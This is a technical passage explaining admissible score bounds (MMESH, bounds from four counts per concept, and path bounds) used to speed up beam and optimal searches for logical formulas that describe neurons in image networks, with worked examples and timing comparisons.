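    new beam = empty
    for each G in candidates:
        if new beam has b formulas and bound(G) < lowest score in new beam:
            stop this loop
        build the mask of G and compute score(G)
        add G to new beam, then keep only the b highest scores
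    beam = new beam
```

This procedure produces the same beam as scoring every candidate. When the loop stops, every remaining candidate has a bound below the b-th best exact score. A candidate's true IoU cannot exceed its bound, so plain beam search would have rejected these candidates too. Both searches start with the same b concepts, so they form the same candidates and keep the same formulas at length two, and likewise at every later length.

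The loop stops only when the next bound is strictly below the b-th best score, so it still scores any formula that might tie with it. If both programs break ties by the same fixed rule, such as alphabetical order, their beams match exactly.

The quality of the bound affects the running time but not the answer. If the bound were 1 for every formula, the search would score every candidate, as plain beam search does. If the bound always equalled the true IoU, the search would score only b formulas at each length, plus any ties.

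For the same reason, a better bound cannot correct the mistakes of beam search. In the six-location example, a beam of three misses the best formula because it drops "c3 AND NOT c1", which scores only 1/3. A bound of 1/3 would be exact for that formula, but it would not show how high the score could be with c2 added. La Rosa and colleagues therefore claim only that their guided search finds the optimal formula inside the beam.

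Some implementations may stop early in ways that this argument doesn't cover. La Rosa and Gilpin describe a guided beam search that ends when no candidate improves on the best score so far. Suppose a neuron fires at 100 locations. Concept A covers only 30 of them, C covers 20 others and 80 locations where the neuron is silent, and D covers only those 80. No formula of length two beats A's score of 0.30, and "A OR C" scores 0.28, but "(A OR C) AND NOT D" scores 0.50. The search would miss this formula because it would stop at length two, even if "A OR C" was in the beam.

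### Earlier uses of the idea

The term "admissible" comes from research on finding paths. Hart, Nilsson and Raphael (1968), in *A Formal Basis for the Heuristic Determination of Minimum Cost Paths*, presented A*, an algorithm that finds the lowest-cost route through a network. At each place it reaches, A* adds the cost so far to an estimate of the remaining cost, and it always continues from the place with the lowest total. For a road map, the estimate can be the straight-line distance to the destination, since no road is shorter. They proved that A* finds a lowest-cost route whenever the estimate never exceeds the true remaining cost. They also noted that A* generally examines fewer places when the estimates are closer to the true cost. Because a search for formulas maximises a score instead of minimising a cost, its estimate must never be too low.

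Subgroup discovery is more closely related. It looks for groups in a database in which some property is unusually common, such as patients of small hospitals who have more complications than other patients. The algorithm in *An Algorithm for Multi-relational Discovery of Subgroups* (Wrobel, 1997) keeps a list of the k best groups found so far, and stops narrowing a group once an "optimistic estimate" shows that no narrower version can make the list.

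A common score for a group is n(p − p₀), where n is its size, p is the share of its members with the property, and p₀ is the share in the whole population. If 30 of 100 patients in a group have complications and the overall rate is 10%, the group scores 100 × (0.3 − 0.1) = 20. Extra conditions can only remove patients. Wrobel's estimate for all narrower groups assumes that all 100 patients remain and all have complications, which gives 100 × (1 − 0.1) = 90. But only 30 of them have complications, so Grosskreutz, Rüping and Wrobel (2008), in *Tight Optimistic Estimates for Fast Subgroup Discovery*, lower the estimate to 30 × (1 − 0.1) = 27. If the k-th best group scores 40, the search can skip the whole branch using the estimate of 27, but not using the estimate of 90. In their experiments, tighter estimates made the search up to about ten times faster. The technique is still used, for example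 in *SubROC* (2025), which looks for subgroups on which a classifier performs exceptionally.

Each estimate applies to a group and everything the search could derive from it, so the search can abandon a branch whose estimate is too low without losing the best group. Such estimates are easy to compute because each added condition shrinks the group. In a neuron formula, OR can enlarge the mask, so there is no equally simple limit on what a longer formula might cover. The first bound for neuron formulas avoids this difficulty by applying to only one formula at a time.

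### The MMESH bound

La Rosa and colleagues named their bound the Min-Max Extension per Sample Heuristic, or MMESH. An "extension" here is the area a concept covers in an image, and a "sample" is an image. They needed a faster search because they wanted to explain several activation ranges of each neuron, and each range requires its own search.

Let A be a formula in the beam and B the concept that the search is about to add. For each image, MMESH uses four measurements of A and the same four of B:

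- the size of the mask, written S_A or S_B;
- the size of its intersection with the activation mask, written I_A or I_B;
- its bounding box, the smallest rectangle that contains the whole mask;
- its largest inscribed rectangle, the largest rectangle that fits inside the mask.

The two masks cannot share more locations than their bounding boxes do, a number that La Rosa and colleagues call MaxOver. They must share at least the locations common to their inscribed rectangles, and the number of these locations is MinOver. Computing either number takes a few comparisons of corner coordinates, regardless of how many pixels the masks contain.

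With N for the number of locations in the image where the neuron fires, MMESH estimates the formula's intersection with the activation mask (Î) and the size of the formula's mask (Ŝ) as follows:

| Formula | Estimated intersection Î | Estimated mask size Ŝ |
|---|---|---|
| A OR B | min(I_A + I_B, N) | max(S_A, S_B, S_A + S_B − MaxOver) |
| A AND B | min(I_A, I_B) | max(MinOver, Î) |
| A AND NOT B | min(I_A, N − I_B) | max(S_A − MaxOver, Î) |

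The bound adds up the estimates for all images and then divides:

bound = ΣÎ / (ΣN + ΣŜ − ΣÎ)

The published OR formula contains a misprint, S_B + S_B − MaxOver instead of S_A + S_B − MaxOver. A program that copied it could overestimate the mask's size and discard good formulas.

Estimating the intersection separately for each image keeps the bound low. Suppose A meets the activation mask at 10 locations, all in one image, and B meets it at 10 locations in a different image. The estimated intersection for "A AND B" is then zero in both images, which is correct. An estimate from the totals for the whole dataset would be min(10, 10) = 10.

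### One image worked through

In an example image, the neuron fires at 100 pixels. Formula A covers 90 pixels, including 40 where the neuron fires, and concept B covers 60, including 30 where it fires. The bounding boxes of A and B share 20 pixels.

For "A OR B", the intersection is largest if A and B cover different firing pixels, which gives 40 + 30 = 70. The mask is smallest if A and B overlap as much as their boxes allow, which gives 90 + 60 − 20 = 130. The bound is 70 / (100 + 130 − 70) = 70/160, or about 0.44. If the b-th best score so far is 0.45, the search skips the formula.

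The true IoU depends on where the two masks overlap. It reaches 0.44 if they share 20 pixels and the neuron fires at none of them. If they share no pixels, it is 70/180, or about 0.39. If they share 20 pixels and the neuron fires at all of them, it is 50/180, or about 0.28. The measurements are the same in all three cases, so no bound that uses only these measurements could be lower than 0.44.

The other two connectives give lower bounds:

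| Formula | Î | Ŝ | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| A OR B | 70 | 130 | 70/160 = 0.44 |
| A AND B | 30 | 30 | 30/100 = 0.30 |
| A AND NOT B | 40 | 70 | 40/130 = 0.31 |

The bound for "A AND B" could be lower still. The two masks share at most 20 pixels, so they cannot share 30 firing pixels, and the true IoU cannot exceed 20/100. MMESH does not account for this because it uses the boxes only to estimate the size of the mask, not the intersection. Adding MaxOver to the list inside the minimum for AND would fix this with almost no extra computation.

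In practice, a search adds up the estimates from every image before comparing the bound with a score, so a single image rarely determines whether the search skips a formula.

### The bound in the six-location example

The six locations can serve as an image one pixel high, in which rectangles become segments. The neuron's mask is 111000. A beam of one starts with c2, whose mask is 110100 and whose bounding segment runs from location 1 to location 4. The segments for c1 (110011) and c3 (101011) run from 1 to 6. The six candidates of length two have these bounds:

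| Candidate | MMESH bound | True IoU |
|---|---|---|
| c2 OR c1 | 3/4 | 1/3 |
| c2 OR c3 | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| c2 AND c1 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| c2 AND c3 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| c2 AND NOT c1 | 1/3 | 0 |
| c2 AND NOT c3 | 1/3 | 1/4 |

The search scores the first three candidates, and the best score is 2/3. The fourth has a bound of 2/3, so the search scores it too. The fifth has a bound of 1/3, which is below the best score, so the search stops after four exact scores instead of six. At length three, it scores two of the three candidates and returns "c2 AND c1", the same answer as plain beam search.

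The saving is small in this example because the masks are tiny and the segments overlap heavily. Sorting by bound can also give a different order from sorting by true score. "c2 OR c1" ties for the highest bound but has a lower IoU than two candidates below it.

### Why MMESH is admissible

The IoU of a formula is I / (N + S − I), where N is the number of locations where the neuron is active, S is the size of the formula's mask, and I is the size of their intersection. S − I is therefore the number of silent locations that the formula covers. A bound that uses estimates Î and Ŝ is safe if, in every image, Î is at least I and Ŝ − Î is at most S − I. Both inequalities still hold when summed over all images, so using the estimates never lowers the numerator or raises the denominator, and the estimated IoU is at least the true IoU.

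The estimated intersections are never lower than the true ones. "A OR B" covers at most I_A + I_B firing locations, and never more than N. "A AND B" covers at most the smaller of I_A and I_B, because every firing location it covers lies in both masks. "A AND NOT B" covers at most the smaller of I_A and N − I_B, because every firing location it covers is one of the I_A inside A and one of the N − I_B outside B.

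The rectangles give lower bounds on the sizes of the masks. The mask of "A OR B" has at least S_A + S_B − MaxOver locations, because A and B share at most MaxOver. It is also at least as large as either A or B, because it contains both. The mask of "A AND B" has at least the MinOver locations common to the inscribed rectangles. The mask of "A AND NOT B" has at least S_A − MaxOver locations, because excluding B removes at most MaxOver locations from A.

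For AND and AND NOT, MMESH also raises Ŝ to Î whenever the rectangle estimate is smaller. This can make Ŝ larger than the true mask size. In the worked image, if A and B share no pixels, the true mask of "A AND B" is empty but Ŝ is 30. The bound is still safe because the denominator uses only the difference Ŝ − Î, which is then zero, and a formula cannot cover fewer than zero silent locations.

La Rosa and colleagues prove admissibility by comparing the estimates with the extreme cases of masks that do not overlap and masks that overlap completely. Their conclusion is correct, but two of their intermediate claims are not. The claim that Ŝ never exceeds the true mask size fails in the case just described, and the claim that Ŝ is never smaller than Î can fail for OR.

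Suppose the neuron fires at 100 pixels, A and B each cover 40 firing pixels and no silent ones, and their boxes share 40 pixels. For A OR B, MMESH estimates an intersection of 80 but a mask size of 40, so the bound is 80 / (100 + 40 − 80) = 80/60, or about 1.33. This bound is valid, but it excludes nothing because no IoU can exceed 1. Adding Î to the list inside the maximum for OR, as the other two formulas already do, would lower the bound to 80/100.

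### How much scoring the bound avoids

La Rosa and colleagues tested how much each kind of information helps. Besides counting the exact scorings of plain beam search on 100 ResNet-18 neurons, they ran three bound-guided versions, with formulas of up to three concepts:

| Version | Information in the bound | Exact scorings (mean) | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain beam search | none | 39,656 | 12,659 |
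| Areas | mask sizes, used to limit the intersection | 23,602 | 3,420 |
| Coordinate-free | measured intersections | 5,990 | 3,066 |
| MMESH | intersections, mask sizes and rectangles | 129 | 712 |

Bounding scores using mask sizes alone avoids about 40% of the exact scorings in plain beam search. This bound is weak because mask sizes do not depend on where the neuron fires. Using measured intersections cuts the remaining scorings by three quarters, and the full bound cuts them by another factor of 46. Overall, MMESH needs about one exact scoring for every 300 in plain beam search.

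The OR formula in the worked image shows how each piece of information lowers a bound:

| Information used | Î | Ŝ | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mask sizes, to limit the intersection | 100 | 100 | 1.00 |
| Measured intersections | 70 | 70 | 0.70 |
| Intersections and mask sizes | 70 | 90 | 0.58 |
| Intersections, mask sizes and boxes | 70 | 130 | 0.44 |

If the b-th best score is 0.45, only the last bound lets the search skip the formula. The experiment has no version that matches the third row. Its coordinate-free version leaves out both the rectangles and the estimate of the mask's size, so the drop from 5,990 to 129 combines their effects. The mask sizes, which are much easier to obtain than the rectangles, probably account for some of that drop.

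The first two rows use corrected versions of the published formulas. For the coordinate-free bound, La Rosa and colleagues set the mask size to zero, which gives Î / (N − Î). This exceeds 1 when Î is more than half of N, and in the worked image it is 70/30, or about 2.33. Setting the mask size to Î instead gives Î/N, or 0.70. The mistake is safe because it only makes the bound too high, and it has little effect at the low scores typical of neurons. If the b-th best score is 0.08, the search skips candidates with an estimated intersection below 7.4% of the activation mask under the printed formula, and below 8% under the corrected one.

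The published areas formula has the same denominator, but its problem is more serious because it allows the estimated intersection for AND and AND NOT to be larger than the activation mask. If A and B each cover 150 pixels of an image with 100 firing pixels, the printed bound for "A AND B" is 150 / (100 − 150), or −3. A search that used this bound would rank "A AND B" last and might wrongly discard it. Capping the intersection at N and setting the mask size to the same value restores a safe bound. The experiment's counts come from a program that may not have followed the printed formulas.

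The number of exact scorings also varies widely between neurons. Its standard deviation is more than five times the mean of 129, which is possible only if a few neurons need far more scorings than the rest. These two figures imply that at least one of the 100 neurons needed about 4,000. The count appears to leave out the first pass over single concepts, since the concept list alone has more than 129 entries.

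La Rosa and colleagues report that running time on one graphics card fell from more than 60 minutes per neuron to less than 2. This speed-up of at least 30 times is well short of the 300-fold drop in exact scorings. At the rate of plain beam search, 129 scorings would take only about 12 seconds, so most of the remaining time must go to other work, such as the first pass, the measurements and the tens of thousands of bounds, each of which is a sum over all the images.

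### What the measurements cost

The program can measure the mask sizes and rectangles of single concepts once and reuse them for every neuron, because they depend only on the probing dataset. The intersections depend on the neuron, but they come from the first pass, which computes them anyway to score the single concepts. (The areas bound doesn't need this pass, so La Rosa and colleagues suggest using it to speed up Network Dissection itself.)

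Formulas in the beam take more computation than single concepts. "Water OR river" has a different mask from either of its concepts, with its own size, intersection, bounding box and inscribed rectangle in every image. The search must measure all of these for every formula in each new beam before it can compute bounds for longer formulas. La Rosa and Gilpin point out that the program must therefore keep the annotations in memory and rely on a graphics card.

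Search time grows with the beam size and the maximum formula length. In La Rosa and Gilpin's later timings on the extended ADE20K, a search with MMESH took 0.62 minutes per neuron with a beam of five, 1.24 with a beam of ten and 2.84 with a beam of twenty. With the beam fixed at five, raising the maximum length from three concepts to ten increased the time from 0.62 to 3.43 minutes. Doubling the length to twenty increased it almost eightfold, to 26.63 minutes. One likely reason is that late additions to a long formula barely change its score, so many candidates have bounds above the b-th best score and the search has to score them exactly.

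MMESH also depends on the shape of the data. Its rectangles are most useful for compact objects. If an image has one car in the top left corner and another in the bottom right, the bounding box of "car" covers nearly the whole image, and MaxOver gives little information about the true overlap. A colour that appears in scattered patches causes the same problem. For sequences such as text, La Rosa and colleagues' definition replaces the rectangles with contiguous segments. For a fully connected unit, each input has only one location, so computing the bound would take about as much work as computing the exact score. La Rosa and Gilpin's later bound needs no rectangles because it uses counts of locations, not their positions.

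## Bounding scores from four counts per concept

MMESH bounds the overlap between two masks by comparing rectangles, so the program has to measure new rectangles in every image for each formula in the beam. La Rosa and Gilpin replaced the rectangles with counts of locations. Their bound needs four counts for each concept, which the program collects in its first pass over the single concepts. They presented the work at the machine-learning conference ICML in July 2026.

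### Locations with one annotation and with several

MMESH's bounds are often too high because it does not measure the actual overlap between two masks. Two concepts can overlap only at locations with at least two concept annotations, so La Rosa and Gilpin treat these locations separately. They call them common, and they call locations with exactly one annotation unique. The black pixel on a cat's leg, labelled cat, leg and black, is common.

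The neuron fires at some locations of each kind and is silent at others, which gives four counts for each concept:

- I_U, the unique intersection: unique locations with the concept where the neuron fires;
- I_C, the common intersection: common locations with the concept where the neuron fires;
- E_U, the unique extras: unique locations with the concept where the neuron is silent;
- E_C, the common extras: common locations with the concept where the neuron is silent.

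In the six-location example, the neuron fires at locations 1, 2 and 3. Locations 3 and 4 are unique because each has only one concept, c3 at location 3 and c2 at location 4. The other four locations are common because each has two or three concepts.

| Concept | Mask | I_U | I_C | E_U | E_C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| c1 | 110011 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| c2 | 110100 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| c3 | 101011 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

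Only the intersections must be measured again for each neuron. The numbers of unique and common locations that a concept covers depend only on the annotations, and subtracting the intersections from these totals gives the extras.

Whether a location is unique depends on the whole concept list, including concepts not in the formula. Adding colours to a dataset of objects, for example, would turn most of its unique locations into common ones. In Cityscapes and the extended ADE20K, no two concepts share a location, so every annotated location is unique. In Broden, a scene label covers the entire image, so objects in an image with a scene label have no unique locations.

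### The score in terms of the counts

A formula has the same four counts as a concept, taken over its own mask. La Rosa and Gilpin show that its IoU is

IoU = (I_U + I_C) / (N + E_U + E_C)

where N is the number of locations at which the neuron fires, and each count is a total over all images.

The numerator is the intersection of the two masks, split into unique and common locations. The denominator is their union, which contains every location where the neuron fires plus the extras, the silent locations that the formula covers. For c1, this gives (0 + 2) / (3 + 0 + 2) = 2/5, as before.

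This is the ordinary IoU rewritten, so it changes no score. La Rosa and Gilpin contrast this exact identity with earlier image segmentation work that approximated IoU statistically.

The identity assumes that every location in a formula's mask has at least one annotation. OR, AND and AND NOT guarantee this because they return 0 when both inputs are 0. La Rosa and Gilpin call such connectives "00-preserving". Every concept mask is 0 at a location with no annotation, so any formula built with these connectives is also 0 there.

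Other connectives can break the identity. "c1 IMPLIES c2" is true wherever c1 is absent or c2 is present. In the six-location example, its mask is 111100, which covers three firing locations and one silent one, for an IoU of 3/4. If we add a seventh location with no annotations, where the neuron is silent, the formula is true there too because c1 is absent, and its IoU falls to 3/5. But the seventh location is neither unique nor common, so the four counts exclude it and still give 3/4.

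A formula that begins with NOT has the same problem, since "NOT blue" covers every unannotated location. "Water AND NOT blue" does not have this problem because it covers only locations with water.

The condition also caps every score, because N includes firing locations with no annotations, which no allowed formula can cover. If a tenth of a neuron's firing locations have no annotations, no formula for that neuron can score above 0.9.

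### What each connective does to unique locations

Let F be the formula so far and c the concept that the search is about to add. The unique counts of the new formula follow exactly from those of F and c:

| New formula | I_U | E_U |
|---|---|---|
| F OR c | I_U(F) + I_U(c) | E_U(F) + E_U(c) |
| F AND c | 0 | 0 |
| F AND NOT c | I_U(F) | E_U(F) |

Every unique location in F's mask has one of F's concepts and no other concept, so c is absent there. OR therefore adds two sets of unique locations that do not overlap. AND removes all the unique locations because none satisfies both sides, while AND NOT keeps all of F's.

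This argument relies on the rule that no concept appears twice in a formula. If c were already in F, the same unique location could satisfy both F and c, and adding the counts would count it twice.

### Minimum and maximum values for common locations

The counts limit how much F and c can overlap at common locations, but don't give the exact overlap. Suppose the neuron fires at 10 common locations, of which F covers 7 and c covers 8. At least 5 must be in both masks, because 7 + 8 is 5 more than 10, and at most 7 can be, because F covers only 7. So "F AND c" covers between 5 and 7 of the locations, "F AND NOT c" covers the rest of F's 7, which is between 0 and 2, and "F OR c" covers between 8 and 10.

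In general, with N_C for the number of common locations where the neuron fires, the limits are:

| New formula | Minimum I_C | Maximum I_C |
|---|---|---|
| F OR c | max(I_C(F), I_C(c)) | min(I_C(F) + I_C(c), N_C) |
| F AND c | max(I_C(F) + I_C(c) − N_C, 0) | min(I_C(F), I_C(c)) |
| F AND NOT c | max(I_C(F) − I_C(c), 0) | min(I_C(F), N_C − I_C(c)) |

The limits for the common extras have the same form, with E_C replacing I_C and the number of silent common locations replacing N_C. Probability theory has equivalent limits for combinations of events, known as the Fréchet inequalities.

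The highest possible score combines the largest intersection with the fewest extras:

bound = (I_U + maximum I_C) / (N + E_U + minimum E_C)

This upper bound is admissible because its numerator is never too small and its denominator is never too large. The largest intersection and the fewest extras can occur together, since the intersection counts firing locations and the extras count silent ones. Combining the smallest intersection with the most extras gives a lower bound on the formula's score. The optimal search uses both the upper and lower bounds.

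### The six-location example

For "c1 OR c3", the unique intersection is 0 + 1 = 1. The common intersections add up to 2 + 1 = 3, but the neuron fires at only two common locations, so the common intersection is at most 2. There are no unique extras, and there are at least 2 common extras, since each concept has 2. The bound is (1 + 2) / (3 + 0 + 2) = 3/5. The formula's mask is 111011, whose true IoU is also 3/5.

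A beam of one starts from c2, as in the MMESH example, and forms six candidates:

| Candidate | MMESH bound | Bound from counts | True IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| c2 AND c1 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| c2 OR c3 | 3/4 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| c2 OR c1 | 3/4 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| c2 AND c3 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| c2 AND NOT c3 | 1/3 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| c2 AND NOT c1 | 1/3 | 0 | 0 |

The search scores "c2 AND c1" first and gets 2/3. The next bound is 1/2, so it stops scoring formulas of length two. At length three it again scores only one formula exactly. That makes two exact scorings after the first pass, compared with six for MMESH and nine for plain beam search. All three searches return "c2 AND c1".

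Every bound in the table equals the true score because, in this example, the counts determine how much each pair of concepts overlaps. Both c1 and c2 cover every common location where the neuron fires. Of the two common locations where it is silent, c1 and c3 cover both and c2 covers neither. In any pair, at least one concept therefore covers all or none of each group of locations, so only one overlap is possible.

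### A loose bound

In their conference slides, La Rosa and Gilpin use the concepts "dog" and "white", whose counts do not fix the overlap:

| Concept | I_U | I_C | E_U | E_C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| White | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The unique counts for "dog OR white" are exact, with an intersection of 1 and extras of 2. The common intersection could be from 2 to 4, and the common extras could be 1 or 2.

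Suppose the neuron fires at one unique location and four common ones, so N is 5. The bound on the score is then (1 + 4) / (5 + 2 + 1) = 5/8, or about 0.63. If every dog at a common location is white and every white thing there is a dog, the true score is (1 + 2) / (5 + 2 + 1) = 3/8, or about 0.38. A search whose b-th best score is 0.5 would have to build the formula's mask to find out that the formula is not good enough.

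The slide omits N_C, a term that can lower the maximum. If the neuron fired at only three common locations, the paper's formula would reduce the maximum intersection from 4 to 3.

### Concepts that never overlap

Two concepts can both lie on common locations without overlapping each other. Suppose an image shows a cat and a dog side by side, and every pixel also has a colour label, which makes all the cat and dog locations common. The cat covers 40 silent locations and the dog covers 30. From the counts alone, we can conclude only that "cat OR dog" has at least 40 common extras, but if no pixel in the dataset is both cat and dog, it has exactly 70.

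To use this information, La Rosa and Gilpin build a table called the disjoint matrix, with a row and a column for every concept. An entry is 1 if the two concepts never share a location anywhere in the probing dataset and 0 otherwise. For Broden's 1,198 concepts, the matrix has about 1.4 million entries. It doesn't depend on the neuron, so a program can build it once.

If c overlaps no concept in F, it cannot overlap F either, because F's mask lies inside the union of its concepts' masks. The common counts then follow the same rules as the unique counts: OR adds them, AND gives an empty mask, and AND NOT leaves F unchanged.

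"F AND NOT c" is then a copy of F with a meaningless extra term. La Rosa and Gilpin set its estimated score to 0 so that the search ignores it. Strictly, this breaks the rule for admissible bounds, since the copy scores as much as F. With a maximum length of three, ignoring the copy cannot lower the best score, because adding another concept to "A AND NOT c" gives the same mask as adding it to A, a formula the search has already scored at length two. Dropping the copy also frees a place in the beam. In longer searches, this could lead to a different answer from plain beam search, though not necessarily a better one, as with any enlargement of the beam.

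The matrix would also help MMESH, whose bounding boxes can overlap even when the objects inside them do not, as when a cat is curled up against a dog. For a pair of disjoint concepts, the program could set the maximum overlap to zero.

### Longer formulas

The added concept is a single concept, so its counts are exact. The formula on the left may have only a range for its common counts, and the calculation carries this range forward. For "dog OR white", the common intersection is between 2 and 4. Suppose "grass" covers one of the four common locations where the neuron fires, leaving 4 − 1 = 3 outside it. For "(dog OR white) AND NOT grass", the maximum is the smaller of 4 and 3, which is 3, and the minimum is 2 − 1 = 1.

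A beam search could avoid much of this uncertainty. It has just built the mask of every formula in the beam, so it could measure each formula's four counts exactly before forming the next candidates. La Rosa and Gilpin's pseudocode instead starts each estimate from the counts of single concepts. Their reason, given for the optimal search, is that storing counts for longer formulas would slow down access and use memory needed for running several searches at once. A beam holds only five formulas, so storing their counts would take little extra memory.

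### Counts for each image or for the whole dataset

The program can apply the limits to each image and then add up the results, or it can add up the counts first and apply the limits once. La Rosa and Gilpin call these the sample and aggregated computations. The aggregated one takes much less computation because it needs one comparison for each quantity instead of one for every image.

The bound is also looser. Suppose a neuron fires at 20 locations in each of two images. Concept A covers all 20 firing locations and 60 silent ones in the first image, and is absent from the second. Concept B covers the same numbers in the second image and is absent from the first. All these locations are common, and A and B overlap only in other images, which are too few to affect the totals.

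| Formula | Bound from each image | Bound from totals |
|---|---|---|
| A OR B | 40 / (40 + 120) = 0.25 | 40 / (40 + 60) = 0.40 |
| A AND B | 0 / 40 = 0 | 20 / 40 = 0.50 |

For "A OR B", the totals allow A and B to cover the same 60 silent locations, even though the silent locations A covers are in different images from those B covers. For "A AND B", the totals allow an overlap of 20 firing locations. If the b-th best score is 0.30, the image-by-image bound rules out both formulas, but the bound from totals rules out neither.

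The version that uses totals takes less computation and is still admissible. The smaller of two counts in each image, summed over all images, is never more than the smaller of the two totals, so using totals can only raise the maximum intersection. By the same reasoning, it can only lower the minimum extras.

Smaller pieces give tighter bounds. When each piece is a single location, every count is 0 or 1 and the limits reduce to the logical operations. The bound then equals the true score but takes as much work as exact scoring. This happens with fully connected units, as it does with MMESH, so for these units only the bound from totals or from groups of inputs saves work.

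The beam search uses only the image-by-image version of the bound, which is more accurate but takes more computation. This is practical because the search has at most tens of thousands of candidates.

### Counts compared with rectangles

Neither bound is always lower than the other. In the single image used earlier to illustrate MMESH, the neuron fires at 100 pixels. A covers 40 of these and 50 silent pixels, B covers 30 and 30, and their bounding boxes share 20 pixels. The bound from counts depends on how many of the pixels are common:

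| Formula | MMESH | All pixels common | Some of each | All pixels unique |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A OR B | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.41 | 0.39 |
| A AND B | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0 |
| A AND NOT B | 0.31 | 0.33 | 0.29 | 0.27 |

In the "some of each" column, the neuron fires at 50 common pixels. A covers 15 of these and 20 common pixels where the neuron is silent, while B covers 10 of each. All other pixels in A and B are unique.

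If every pixel is common, the rectangles give tighter upper bounds than the counts for OR and AND NOT, because they limit the overlap between A and B to 20 pixels. If a good part of each mask is unique, the counts give tighter bounds for all three connectives, and if every pixel is unique, they give the true scores. The smaller of two admissible bounds is also admissible, so a program could compute both and use the smaller one, but it would then have to measure the rectangles.

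### Running times

La Rosa and Gilpin timed plain beam search and the two bound-guided versions on 50 neurons of ResNet-18, with a beam of five and formulas of up to three concepts. The table gives averages per neuron:

| Dataset | Search | Exact scorings | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes (25 concepts, no overlaps) | Counts | 5.9 | 0.17 |
| | MMESH | 121 | 10.37 |
| | Plain | 716 | 2.77 |
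| ADE20K, extended (847, no overlaps) | Counts | 10 | 11.6 |
| | MMESH | 39 | 38.4 |
| | Plain | 37,979 | 450 |
| Broden (1,198, frequent overlaps) | Counts | 27 | 123 |
| | MMESH | 43 | 102 |
| | Plain | 53,775 | 5,929 |

On Cityscapes, MMESH takes almost four times as long as a search with no bound. It avoids about 600 exact scorings, but each would take only 0.004 seconds, so it saves little more than two seconds. Its remaining work, including measuring rectangles, takes about ten seconds. The search with counts measures no rectangles and finishes in a fraction of a second.

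On the extended ADE20K, the search with counts is more than three times as fast as MMESH and 39 times as fast as plain beam search. Every annotated location is unique, so its bounds equal the true scores and it scores only the five formulas it keeps at each length. That makes ten for lengths two and three, which is the average that La Rosa and Gilpin report. (The lower figure on Cityscapes probably arises because formulas already in the beam compete with new ones, so the program can skip a new formula that cannot displace any of them.)

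On Broden, the search with counts needs fewer exact scorings than MMESH but takes about 20% longer. La Rosa and Gilpin don't explain the difference. One possible reason is that each bound takes more arithmetic when concepts overlap, since the program has to find limits for both the intersection and the extras in every image. The gap is small, and its direction depends on the network:

| Network, on Broden | Counts | MMESH | Plain |
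|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 123 s | 102 s | 5,929 s |
| AlexNet | 149 s | 159 s | 6,673 s |
| DenseNet-161 | 144 s | 135 s | 6,556 s |

For AlexNet and DenseNet-161, the time per neuron has a standard deviation of more than 30 seconds, several times the difference between the two averages. The two bounds are therefore about equally fast on overlapping concepts, and both are more than 40 times as fast as plain beam search.

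A tighter bound would probably save little more time. The first pass over single concepts would take about 10 seconds on the extended ADE20K and about 130 on Broden at plain beam search's average time per exact scoring. Scoring a single concept is somewhat faster than that average because there are no masks to combine, but the estimate suggests that the first pass accounts for most of the 11.6 and 123 seconds. The search for formulas would then take only a little longer than Network Dissection.

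### Longer searches and larger beams

The advantage over MMESH grows with the maximum length. La Rosa and Gilpin measured these average times per neuron on the extended ADE20K, with a beam of five:

| Maximum length | Counts | MMESH |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.19 min | 0.62 min |
| 5 | 0.28 min | 1.28 min |
| 10 | 0.28 min | 3.43 min |
| 20 | 0.42 min | 26.63 min |

For formulas of length twenty, the search with counts is more than 60 times as fast as MMESH. Enlarging the beam from five to twenty raises the count-based search's time only from 0.17 to 0.20 minutes, but more than quadruples the time for MMESH. An exact bound lets the search skip every candidate that scores too low, even by a small margin.

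But the extended ADE20K is the most favourable kind of dataset for this test, because its concepts do not overlap and the bounds therefore remain exact at any length. The sorting method described earlier also finds the best formula on this dataset without beam search. On Broden, the ranges for the common counts can widen with each added concept, so the search may have to score more and more formulas. La Rosa and Gilpin report no times for Broden beyond length three, and the result at length twenty may not carry over to it.

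The counts also reduce memory requirements. Unlike MMESH, the search with counts needs the annotations only for the first pass and for exact scoring. On Broden, it scores about 27 formulas exactly per ResNet-18 neuron. La Rosa and Gilpin point out that a program can therefore load annotations from disk when it needs them and can more easily run several searches at once on modest hardware. Their timings do not measure this benefit, since they ran every search on one workstation without parallel processes.

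## Searching the whole space for the best formula

A bound on a single formula's score makes beam search faster but doesn't prevent it from missing the best formula. In the six-location example, "c3 AND NOT c1" scores only 1/3 but leads to the best formula. Safely discarding such a formula requires an upper bound on the scores that can be reached by adding more concepts to it.

A path bound is an upper limit on the IoU of every formula that the search can still build from a given one. If a formula's path bound is lower than an IoU that another formula is known to reach, the search can discard the first formula and all its continuations. Optimistic estimates in subgroup discovery work the same way, but a path bound must also allow for OR, which can enlarge the mask.

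La Rosa and Gilpin use path bounds in their optimal search. The search returns the highest-scoring formula that stays within the length limit, repeats no concepts and follows the one-at-a-time rule.

### How much further concepts can add

A path bound depends on t, which is how many more concepts the formula can take. With a maximum length of three, t is 2 for a single concept and 1 for a formula of length two. La Rosa and Gilpin point out that if formulas could grow without limit, the best reachable score would approach 1 from any starting point, so the bound would exclude nothing.

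The search starts from the four counts of each concept: the unique and common intersections, I_U and I_C, and the unique and common extras, E_U and E_C. For each count, it sorts the concepts by value and computes two kinds of summary:

- Top_t is the sum of the t largest values. It limits how much t further concepts could add.
- Bott_1 is the smallest value. Every further concept has at least this much.

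In their conference slides, La Rosa and Gilpin illustrate this with the formula "dog OR white", which has 2 unique extras. The two concepts with the most unique extras in the example have 6 and 5, so Top_1 is 6 and Top_2 is 6 + 5 = 11. Joining one more concept with OR can raise the formula's unique extras to at most 2 + 6 = 8, and joining two more, to at most 2 + 11 = 13.

For the minimum, the slides add the smallest values instead. The two smallest are 0 and 1, so a formula that adds two more concepts has at least 2 + 0 + 1 = 3 unique extras. This minimum is wrong for a formula that stops after one more concept, which could still have 2. The paper's formula for the minimum gives 2, which holds in either case.

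For the six-location example, the summaries are as follows:

| Count | c1 | c2 | c3 | Top_1 | Top_2 | Bott_1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
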